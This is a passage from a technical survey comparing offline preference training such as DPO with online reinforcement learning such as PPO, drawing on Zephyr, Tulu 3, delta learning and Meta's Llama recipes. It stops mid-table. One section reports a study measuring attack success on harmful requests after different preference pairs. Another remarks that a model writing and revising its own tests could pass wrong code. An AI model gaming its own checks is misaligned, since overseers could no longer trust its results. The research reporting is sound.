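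This advantage may not carry over to language models. A language model gives the probability of any answer, which makes the KL penalty easy to compute. For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished image is intractable, so policy-gradient methods either drop the penalty or replace it with a looser one. Filtering avoids this problem because it limits drift without computing any probabilities, but PPO doesn't have the problem with text.

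*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) constructs a case in which a flawed reward model gives the same top score to a small region of answers, only some of which are truly good. No algorithm that relies on those scores can tell the good answers from the rest, so even the best algorithm can lose a large amount of true reward. Best-of-n, a distilled model and a PPO policy could then all earn the same score from the reward model and still differ in quality.

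## Preference pairs written by stronger models

RSO and BoNBoN train a policy on answers from its own starting model. Developers can instead have a pool of other models write the answers, ask a strong model such as GPT-4 to grade them, and run DPO on the resulting pairs. The policy doesn't have to find good answers by sampling, because better models have already written some. But such a dataset lacks the policy's own mistakes, which online training penalises as they appear.

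Zephyr and Tulu 3, two well-known open models trained with DPO, relied on this kind of data. Their success is part of the evidence for offline training, but much of it may be due to the teacher models.

### One prompt through the UltraFeedback pipeline

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and assembled a pool of 17 models, ranging from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4. For each prompt, they had four randomly chosen models each write an answer. To vary the answers further, they gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty.

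One prompt asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. The models drawn to answer it were Falcon-40B-Instruct, GPT-4, LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B. Falcon wrote two sentences recommending the morning or afternoon. GPT-4's answer recommended taking the supplements with a meal containing healthy fats and added that mornings may be better for sleep. LLaMA2 wrote a list of four guidelines with several warnings, and UltraLM wrote three paragraphs on sunlight, location and dosage.

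GPT-4 then graded all four answers together, using a written standard for each score from 1 to 5 and giving a reason for each grade. For instruction following, it gave a 3 to Falcon's answer, a 4 to its own because it lacked detail, and a 5 to both LLaMA2's and UltraLM's. It graded truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness in separate rounds.

To build a DPO pair, a developer averages each answer's four grades, takes the answer with the highest average as the preferred one, and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. Suppose the averages are 3.25 for Falcon, 4.25 for GPT-4, 4.5 for LLaMA2 and 4.75 for UltraLM. UltraLM's answer is then the preferred one. If Falcon's is picked as the rejected one, DPO trains the policy to favour UltraLM's long answer with many conditions over Falcon's short answer without them. The policy wrote neither answer, and it might never have made Falcon's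 omissions.

GPT-4's grades and human judgements are both noisy. On 400 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Guessing at random among win, tie and loss would give 33% agreement.

### Zephyr

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model from Mistral 7B, an open base model. They first ran SFT on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, then DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest average grade as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics cards and needed no human labels.

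The table compares Zephyr with other chat models. The AlpacaEval score here is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Parameters | Preference training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | DPO, AI feedback | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 7 billion | PPO, AI feedback | 6.19 | 87.8 |
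| Llama2-Chat | 70 billion | RLHF, human feedback | 6.86 | 92.7 |
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 70 billion | PPO, AI feedback | Not reported | 95.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Not public | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4 |

Zephyr, a small model trained offline in an afternoon, beat a model ten times its size on MT-Bench and finished about two points behind it on AlpacaEval. These results don't isolate the effect of using DPO instead of PPO, because even the smaller Xwin-LM, which looks like the natural baseline, started from a different base model and used different data. Zephyr also led Xwin-LM by 61.4% to 50.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a gap that large probably existed before preference training.

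GPT-4 graded both the training pairs and the benchmark answers, so Zephyr may have learned to match GPT-4's preferences as well as to give better answers. Tunstall and colleagues name GPT-4's bias towards verbose answers and towards models distilled from it as their main limitation. They also found Zephyr much worse than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding.

The Zephyr paper's ablation is more informative because it holds the base model constant. After SFT on the dialogues, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench and 85.7% on AlpacaEval. Filtering UltraFeedback for the top-graded answers and running another epoch of SFT on them lowered these scores to 6.19 and 78.5%, while an epoch of DPO on pairs from the same data raised them to 7.00 and 86.1%. The AlpacaEval gain from DPO is well within the standard errors of about 1.2 points, but the loss from SFT is not. Two more epochs of DPO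 produced the final Zephyr, even though the model already ranked the training pairs almost perfectly after the first epoch.

### Tulu 3's preference data

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, adapted the UltraFeedback pipeline for *Tülu 3* (2024). They updated the pool of models, again drew four models per prompt, and had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects. The answer with the highest average score became the preferred one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one.

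The Tulu 3 team also added answers from the model they were about to train, the Tulu 3 SFT model. The base mix contains 96,911 off-policy pairs, with both answers from other models, and 19,444 pairs the team calls on-policy. In the on-policy pairs, the SFT model wrote one answer and another model wrote the other. The SFT model therefore wrote only about 8% of the answers in the base mix, all before DPO began. With pairs from other sources added, the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs.

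Lambert and colleagues compared a fully off-policy dataset with one in which every pair included an answer from the SFT model, and with a combination of the two. Including on-policy answers improved average performance, though they show this result in a chart and don't state the margin. Other data choices had modest effects. For example, 14 mixes of prompts averaged between 60.5 and 62.3 across the development benchmarks. Tang and colleagues also found that offline training improved when the SFT model wrote at least one answer in each pair.

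Their other ablations help to show which parts of the pipeline matter:

- Adding new prompts improved the trained model. Making more pairs from the same four UltraFeedback answers did not, even when it expanded the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000.
- Prompts left out of the SFT stage worked slightly better than prompts the model had already trained on.
- Replacing GPT-4o with a weaker judge made little difference. On the same 10,000 prompts and answers, GPT-4o's grades led to an average score of 57.3, those of Llama 3.1 405B to 57.2, and those of Llama 3.1 70B to 56.6.

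If a 70-billion-parameter open model can grade almost as usefully as GPT-4o, the dataset's value can't depend much on the details of GPT-4o's judgement. The answers are also replaceable, even though the grading result would make them the likelier source of the teacher's contribution.

### Learning from the difference between weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a preference pair can improve a model even if neither answer is better than what the model already writes, because the model learns from the difference in quality between them (the "delta"). SFT trains the model to copy the preferred answer, including its weaknesses. DPO trains the model toward whatever distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one, and the model may take that change further than either example did.

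In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The experiment illustrates a danger of fixed pairs, since nothing in the data showed when more headings became absurd. An online judge could have penalised the excess when it appeared.

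The effect on general ability was smaller. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. DPO on the remaining pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the preferred answers lowered it to 56.1. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, and training it on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

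They then rebuilt the Tulu 3 preference data without strong models. For the same prompts, a small model wrote every preferred answer and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. Instead of using a judge, they assumed the larger model's answer was better, which saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o fees. All the runs below start from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model.

| Preference pairs | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Trained model's average on 11 benchmarks |
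|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. It also matched the OLMo 2 preference data when training started from a different model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, averaging 55.0 against 54.8. When GPT-4o regraded the Qwen pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave a score of 62.9.

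However, the "weak" Qwen 2.5 3B is much better at mathematics than the Tulu 3 SFT model, scoring 63.1% on the MATH benchmark against 31.2%, though the two are about equal on average. The trained model's gain in mathematics, to 42.6%, could therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. Instruction following provides cleaner evidence. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit constraints, the two Qwen models scored 64.0% and 44.2%, the SFT model 71.3% and the trained model 78.6%, so neither teacher could have supplied that level of performance by example. But the SFT model had also learned from strong supervision, including GPT-4o's answers, and DPO may have brought out abilities acquired then.

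#### Why a weak pair can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each input $x$ is a random $d$-dimensional vector, and a vector $\theta^*$ determines its correct label. Each model is also a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the cosine of its angle with $\theta^*$. Let this cosine be $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the teacher that supplies the preferred labels and $\alpha_r$ for the teacher that supplies the rejected ones, with $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$.

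When the teachers agree on an input, the preferred and rejected labels cancel and the student learns nothing. Averaged over all inputs, the updates move the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}, \qquad \langle v, \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0$$

This direction has a positive component towards the truth however inaccurate both teachers are. But the student also picks up the part of $v$ that comes from the teachers' errors. Write $v_\perp$ for the part of $v$ at right angles to $\theta^*$, and $s_\perp$ for the same part of the student's own vector, scaled to length one. The first small steps improve the student if

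$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle s_\perp, v_\perp \rangle > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfect accuracy. The second is harmful when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's, but it is usually small because random errors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would help once $d$ exceeds 2,000. Training must also stop before the teachers' errors build up.

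This result may not carry over to language models, mainly because of its assumption about errors. Language models learn from much of the same text and often from one another's answers, so their mistakes may well be correlated. The proof also starts from the average effect of a very simple loss, whereas DPO weights each pair by how badly the policy currently ranks it.

#### Where delta learning fails

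Geng and colleagues trained the Tulu 3 SFT model on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average difference in score up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The difference in the original Tulu 3 data is also above that level, which helps explain why pairs from much weaker models could match it. Pairs whose preferred answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than the difference would predict, so the quality of the preferred answer still matters when it is far below that of the model being trained.

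Two pairings made the student model worse than it was before DPO. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers, and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because DPO then suppresses good behaviour. Strong answers therefore don't guarantee a useful pair, and nobody has a rule that predicts which positive differences in quality will help.

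### Which comparisons gave both sides the same teacher?

Suppose a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback ties with a PPO model trained on human labels. The DPO model learned from GPT-4's grades and from answers by some of the best models available, while the PPO model learned only from which of two answers people preferred. The tie could mean that sampling new answers during training adds little, or that it adds about as much as the stronger models' grades and answers did. Zephyr's comparison with Llama2-Chat is ambiguous in the same way, and the two also have different base models.

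Before Zephyr, Cui and colleagues showed that the same supervision can also be used for online training. They trained a reward model on about 750,000 pairs, 45% of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from datasets of human choices and forum votes. PPO with this reward model raised UltraLM-13B's average win rate on three chat benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%. They didn't run DPO on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show which method makes better use of GPT-4's grades. PPO probably didn't take full advantage of the reward model. On AlpacaEval, the PPO model won 86.3% of comparisons, while using the reward model to choose the best of 16 answers from the original model won 91.5%, although at a higher sampling temperature.

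The controlled comparisons are fairer tests. Ivison and colleagues trained both methods on the same preference datasets, Tang and colleagues used the same golden model's judgements for both, and Lanchantin and colleagues used no answers from a teacher model, even for offline DPO. Online training generally did better in all three, though only narrowly in the first. When the supervision comes from one source, offline methods match online ones less often than Zephyr's results suggest.

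Even when DPO and PPO train on the same pairs, they use the teacher's answers differently. DPO directly adjusts the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers, whereas PPO uses them only to train the reward model, and the policy has to reach good answers through its own sampling. A fairer comparison would start both methods from the same SFT model, use one judge throughout, and train the online policy on the teacher's pairs before it begins sampling. The online phase would then measure what fresh samples add to a good fixed dataset.

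Delta learning weakens one version of the objection. If small models can write pairs as useful as Tulu 3's, a fixed dataset doesn't always need answers beyond the policy's ability, and offline success need not come from a stronger model's knowledge. But both sides of that comparison used offline DPO, so it supports replacing one fixed dataset with a cheaper one and doesn't show how well an online run from the same SFT model would have done.

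### Pairs from several models and safety

Average scores can also hide a drawback of using other models' answers. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on different sets of preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers that received a 5. A second, cruder measure counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. The table averages the results over the six models, and lower is safer.

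| Source of the pairs | Attack success, GPT-4o as judge | Attack success, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 14.3 | 54.2 |
| Answers from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22.2 | 36.3 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 25.7 | 73.7 |
| Answers from six similar-sized models, ranked by a reward model | 28.3 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | 53.8 | 77.3 |
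| A larger open model's answer preferred to the model's own | 54.8 | 85.0 |

The largest gap, between the first row and the last two, reflects changes in both the source of the answers and how the preferred one was chosen. A reward model ranked the model's own answers, but in the direct pairings the stronger model's answer won automatically, whether or not it was safer. It is fairer to compare only the sets that the reward model ranked. Among these, a model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models with GPT-4o as judge, but the pool of 11 models did as well or better on every model by the refusal measure. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, since an answer can be harmless without containing a stock refusal. Still, the evidence that a model's own answers beat a well-ranked pool is weaker than the evidence that automatic pairing does harm.

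Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to shortcuts. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model in training wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. The policy could lower its loss by learning GPT-4o's style without learning which requests to refuse. They tried to find the shortcut in a related set that paired human-chosen answers with the model's own. Matching the average length of the answers changed the attack rate only from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, and matching the answers for relevance raised it to 53%, so the shortcut wasn't length, formatting or relevance alone.

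Cui and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem when they built UltraFeedback, so they included models of different sizes from the same series to make one style appear in both good and bad answers. The delta-learning pairs have some of this protection because both answers come from one model family. Automatic pairing with a single strong model removes it because that model writes every preferred answer.

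The choice of pairs made almost no difference on general tasks, where each model's averages stayed within about two points of each other. These similar scores are weak evidence of equal quality, because all five tests measure knowledge, common sense or truthfulness, which preference training often changes little. PPO had raised UltraLM's chat win rate by 16.8 points but its average on similar tests by only one point.

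The damage may be much smaller in ordinary recipes. Tulu 3 used a judge to choose between answers from many models and included safety data in its SFT stage. For the 405-billion-parameter version, DPO reduced the average on six safety tests from 87.7 to 85.5, while the overall average, which includes safety, rose from 77.5 to 79.6.

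## Meta's Llama recipes: from PPO to DPO and back to online training

Zephyr and Tulu 3 learned largely from answers that other developers' models had written. Meta had enough annotators and computing power to keep collecting new judgements on its own models' answers. Llama 2 combined filtering with PPO, Llama 3 replaced PPO with DPO, and Llama 4 returned to online reinforcement learning. The move to DPO is important evidence because Meta reported that it also tried PPO and found DPO better.

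### Llama 2: rejection sampling first, PPO later

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. The SFT stage used only 27,540 examples written for Meta. The resulting model's answers were often as good as those the annotators wrote, which suggested that annotators could contribute more by comparing answers than by writing them.

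Meta's annotators made more than 1.4 million comparisons, in weekly batches. For each prompt, they chose between answers from two versions of the model and rated how much better the preferred one was. Meta used these comparisons to train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It needed new batches because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the chat model's answers change.

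Meta used these reward models to train five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until V4. After that, it applied PPO to the model from rejection sampling, then sampled again.

At first, each version trained only on answers from the version before it. V3 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, so later versions also trained on the best answers from all earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues say this improved performance considerably, but give no figures. If they are right, older off-policy answers helped by preserving abilities the latest model had begun to lose.

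### Breadth and depth

Touvron and colleagues write that rejection sampling and PPO differ mainly in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has breadth because the model generates many answers to each prompt and is trained on the best. PPO generates one answer per prompt but has depth, since each new batch comes from a policy already updated on the previous batch.

Suppose the best answer to a prompt requires three independent changes to the model's usual behaviour, and the model makes each change 5% of the time. Twenty samples have a 64% chance of including any particular change, but all three appear together in one answer in 8,000, so twenty samples will almost certainly miss the best answer. If each change raises the reward by itself, training on the better samples makes one change common, and further samples from the updated policy can then include the others. Repeated updates can therefore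 reach answers that no practical number of samples from the initial policy would contain.

In Llama 2, PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations, each with a batch of 512 and new answers from the latest policy, while rejection sampling drew new answers only once per model version. Touvron and colleagues point out that repeating rejection sampling reduces the difference between the two algorithms, since each round samples from an updated model.

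Each iteration of PPO on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so 200 to 400 iterations took between 18 and 37 hours. The software that split the model across graphics cards also made generation about 20 times slower at first. Meta largely solved this by reassembling the weights before each round of generation, a step that DPO on stored answers doesn't need.

Meta sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on them, to pass on some of the larger model's abilities. Filtering a small model's own answers can only select from what it could already write. For the smaller models, "rejection sampling" therefore meant off-policy SFT on a stronger model's answers. Touvron and colleagues left the effect of this distillation for future work, so the smaller models' scores are poor evidence about filtering a model's own answers.

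### What PPO added to Llama 2

Llama 2 was already competitive with ChatGPT before Meta introduced PPO. From V3 onwards, it won more than half of their comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, as scored by Meta's own reward models. These scores may have favoured Llama 2, since Meta had trained it to score well on those reward models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the margin was smaller, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. In the human evaluation of helpfulness, the largest model beat ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and tied on 31.5%.

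Touvron and colleagues chart the progress of successive versions, but they don't quantify PPO's contribution when they discuss the chart. A rise from V4 to V5 wouldn't isolate it, because Meta was also collecting new comparisons and improving its reward models. Meta also ran PPO after rejection sampling, so even a precise measurement would show only how much an additional online stage helped, not whether PPO alone would have beaten rejection sampling alone.

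### One round of Llama 3

For Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, Meta dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains the choice of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO as a way to keep training simple, since more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Meta repeated the following process six times:

1. Annotators compare answers from two different models to each prompt. They rate the strength of their preference, and sometimes edit the preferred answer to improve it further.
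2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs with similar answers.
3. The best available chat model, usually from the previous round, writes 10 to 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts. The reward model selects the best one.
4. Meta fine-tunes the pre-trained model on the selected answers, along with synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data.
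5. DPO trains the resulting model on the most recent comparisons, most of which involve answers from the best models of earlier rounds.

At each stage, Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings. SFT starts from the pre-trained model, so improvements seem to carry over between rounds mainly through the answers that better models generate, as in ReST-EM.

For both the reward model and DPO, Meta used only pairs in which annotators rated one answer "better" or "significantly better" than the other. Llama 2's results help explain this choice, because they show that a model can learn little from labels on close pairs. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of the helpfulness pairs with a significant difference, but on only 55% of those with a negligible one, barely above chance.

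Meta also had to filter data differently for its largest model. The versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved when trained on data from a larger model, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output didn't help and sometimes made it worse. For coding, Meta therefore checked the model's solutions with automatic tools and tests, and asked it to repair those that failed. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. The model wrote the tests and could revise them, so passing did not prove that a solution was correct.

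Meta applied another filter to coding answers from rejection sampling, keeping only those that an earlier Llama 3 model rated good for both correctness and style. Benchmark scores initially fell, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult prompts. Meta fixed this by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

### The DPO settings and what they prevent

Meta used DPO with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The learning rate limits the size of each update, and $\beta$ determines how quickly a preference pair's weight in the gradient falls as training on it moves the policy away from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls from one half to 12% once the policy has shifted the log odds between the two answers by 20. At $\beta = 0.5$, a shift of only 4 would reduce it as much, which would keep the policy closer to the reference model.

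Meta also changed the loss in two ways. First, it masked special formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message, in both the preferred and rejected answers. Because these tokens appear in both, the standard DPO loss pushes the model to make them more and less likely at the same time. Meta found that including them in the loss could make the model repeat text at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, and it suspects this conflict was the cause.

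The other change was to add a likelihood term for the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - 0.2\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Like the SFT term in BoNBoN, the added term keeps training from making both answers less likely. It also helps the model keep the desired formatting. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the added term rises by 1.0, so the total loss increases.

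This calculation assumes that the term sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response. Meta doesn't specify whether it divides that sum by the response's length. The average response in its preference data had 284 tokens, so dividing by length would make the term hundreds of times weaker.

### Meta's comparison of DPO with PPO

Meta gives its evidence against PPO in one sentence, reporting that it explored on-policy algorithms such as PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. It includes no scores, compute figures or PPO settings with this statement. It also doesn't specify which size of model it tested, which reward model PPO used, or how much it tuned each method.

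The claim about compute is plausible. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes 810 gigabytes. PPO typically keeps four models loaded, though not all of them need to be that large. DPO needs only two and generates no text during training.

But Llama 3's full recipe still generated a lot of text, because rejection sampling required 10 to 30 answers per prompt in every round. Meta had the advantage of being able to run this sampling as a separate job, using software designed for generation. Managing memory more efficiently, including by sharing each stored prompt between its answers, more than doubled the speed. DPO therefore saved compute in the preference-training stage, but the recipe still needed compute for sampling.

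The claim about performance is harder to assess. Meta had already used PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, so its PPO baseline is less likely to have been completely incompetent. It also had good reason to want the better method, since it was choosing one for its own flagship model. But a team under time pressure may reasonably abandon PPO after a few disappointing runs, and without the settings, nobody outside Meta can tell whether that happened. Outsiders also can't tell whether the difference in performance was larger than the noise.

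Llama 3.1 405B reached a very high standard for its time without PPO. In Meta's evaluation, it scored 88.6% on IFEval, compared with 88.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85.6% for GPT-4o. The models differed in much more than their preference training, so these scores don't measure how DPO compares with PPO.

### Six rounds of new data

The RLHF Book's course slides, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe Llama 3 as a recipe with no online reinforcement learning, in which the reward model is used only for filtering. This is accurate for a single round, because Meta fixes the DPO pairs before that training stage begins. Across rounds, however, improved models generated new answers for annotators to judge. Meta preferred the newest comparisons because they better matched what the current policy would generate.

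The recipe is therefore a form of iterative DPO with human judges, although the pairs were not fully on-policy. The two answers came from different models, which could differ in training data and strengths, and some preferred answers included human edits. DPO also trained a newly fine-tuned model that had written neither answer. Still, these pairs were much closer to the policy than a public dataset collected once from unrelated models. Meta's statement about PPO concerns DPO on frequently renewed pairs, so it is not evidence that DPO on a fixed dataset would have done as well.

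Six rounds also left room for improvement from more frequent sampling. Lanchantin and colleagues, who include several Meta researchers, compared offline and online DPO on a model from this family, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, online DPO led by 30 points with GPT-4 as the judge and by 22 points with GPT-4o. The win rate with GPT-4o was 21.3% before further training, 38.3% after offline DPO and 60.1% after online DPO.

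Gains this large may not carry over to Meta's goals. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the model for instruction following with one reward model, while Meta needed its models to handle many other tasks. The reward model and the GPT judges may also have shared preferences that Meta's annotators did not. And the experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model, so it can't show whether online DPO would have been worth the cost at 405 billion parameters.

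### The return to online training

Meta began to move back towards online methods before Llama 4. In a December 2024 post, reproduced in heise online's *Llama 3.3*, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed the new 70-billion-parameter model's improvement to advances in post-training, including "online preference optimization". The phrase could refer to online DPO, so Meta had not necessarily returned to PPO.

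Llama 3.3 scored 92.1% on IFEval, 4.6 points more than Llama 3.1 70B, according to Meta's figures in OSS Report's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*. Meta had singled out IFEval when it preferred DPO to PPO, so this result gives some reason not to read that preference as a case against online training in general. But Meta didn't publish a version of Llama 3.3 trained without the online step, and other changes could account for some or all of the gain.

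Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a sequence centered on online reinforcement learning, with light SFT before it and light DPO after it. Meta found that too much SFT and DPO could constrain the model's exploration during online training and reduce accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. For example, if SFT leaves a policy using one approach to a problem 99% of the time, eight samples have only about an 8% chance of including any other approach, and the policy can't learn that an alternative earns a higher reward without trying it.

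For Llama 4, Meta kept SFT light by using Llama models to identify easy examples and removing more than half of the data. It removed 95% for Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training when Meta described it. During online training, Meta alternated between updating the model and using it to select prompts of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth, it also dropped prompts with zero advantage. Llama 4 thus relied heavily on filtering, but much of that filtering selected prompts for online training rather than replacing it. Meta used DPO last, to correct remaining problems with response quality.

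Meta also rebuilt its training software for Behemoth. The new system placed different models on separate GPUs and ran the parts of online training asynchronously, which Meta says made training about ten times more efficient. This weakened one of the practical arguments for DPO. But Meta does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm or report results for Llama 4 without the online stage, so its case for online training is as hard to check as its earlier case for DPO.

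### Muse Spark and the limits of the sequence

Meta has disclosed even less about Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, released in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that each doubling of reinforcement learning steps added roughly the same amount to the success rate on training problems. This was true both for single attempts and for solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Meta takes this as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. Accuracy also rose on held-out problems.

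The training rewarded correct answers and penalised long reasoning. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved again by extending its solutions. Meta doesn't name the algorithm or mention any SFT or DPO stage, so it is unclear whether it still uses preference pairs. *Life After Llama*, an article about the release, also lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

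Meta may have been right about DPO in 2024, even though it later returned to online training. It explained its choice for Llama 3 in terms of compute and performance, with instruction following as the main example, but changed its approach for Llama 4 because of concerns about exploration in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta also changed the architecture, data and training software between the two models. Any of these changes could have affected which method was the better choice. Separating their effects would require a comparison from the same starting model, with published settings and scores.

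## Open recipes built on DPO: Tulu, OLMo, Nemotron and Qwen

Meta published no scores from the comparison that led it to choose DPO over PPO for Llama 3. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, releases the training data for its Tulu and OLMo models and checkpoints from each training stage, so outsiders can measure how much DPO contributed and how much a later online stage added. NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen models also went through DPO in 2024, but both have since shifted towards online reinforcement learning.

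### What a recipe can prove

A developer's choice of training method may have little to do with which method works best. Lambert and colleagues used DPO throughout the development of Tulu 3 because it was simple and quick to experiment with, instead of doing more expensive work on methods such as PPO. The strength of the final model shows that DPO was good enough for their purpose, but doesn't by itself rule out that PPO would have done better.

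Scores after each stage are more informative, but they don't by themselves show which method is better, because an earlier stage may have made gains that a later one could also have made. If DPO raises a model's average by 4 points and reinforcement learning then adds 0.4, reinforcement learning might have produced some of those 4 points had it gone first. To compare the methods, a developer has to start both from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) or remove one stage and keep the others. Lambert and colleagues compared DPO and PPO from the same checkpoint, and the OLMo 3 team trained versions without the DPO stage or without the reinforcement learning stage.

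### Length-normalised DPO in Tulu 3

Tulu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The recipe begins with SFT on about 939,000 prompts, followed by DPO on several hundred thousand preference pairs, most of them generated by other models. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses PPO to train the policy online on problems that a program can check.

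The DPO stage uses a variant of the loss that divides each log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, written $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Standard DPO sums the changes in log-probability over all the tokens in an answer, which gives long answers more influence. Suppose the preferred answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The preferred answer's sum rises by 4 and the rejected answer's by 1, so the margin grows by 3, although the policy has learned nothing about why one answer is better. Length normalisation divides each sum by the number of tokens, so both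 terms rise by 0.01 and the margin stays the same. Normalisation matters because human and AI judges both tend to favour long answers, so the preferred answer in a pair is often the longer one.

An average over tokens is much smaller than a sum, so $\beta$ has to be larger. Tulu 3 uses $\beta = 5$, which is identical to standard DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ when both answers are 50 tokens long, and with $\beta = 0.01$ when both are 500 tokens long.

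### DPO, SimPO and PPO from the same checkpoint

Lambert and colleagues chose this loss after testing several algorithms on an early SFT checkpoint, with UltraFeedback as the preference data. They tested SimPO, which also averages over length but drops the reference model and adds a target margin between the preferred and rejected answers. For PPO, they trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and had the policy answer the same prompts.

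| Method | Settings tried | Average benchmark score of each run |
|---|---|---|
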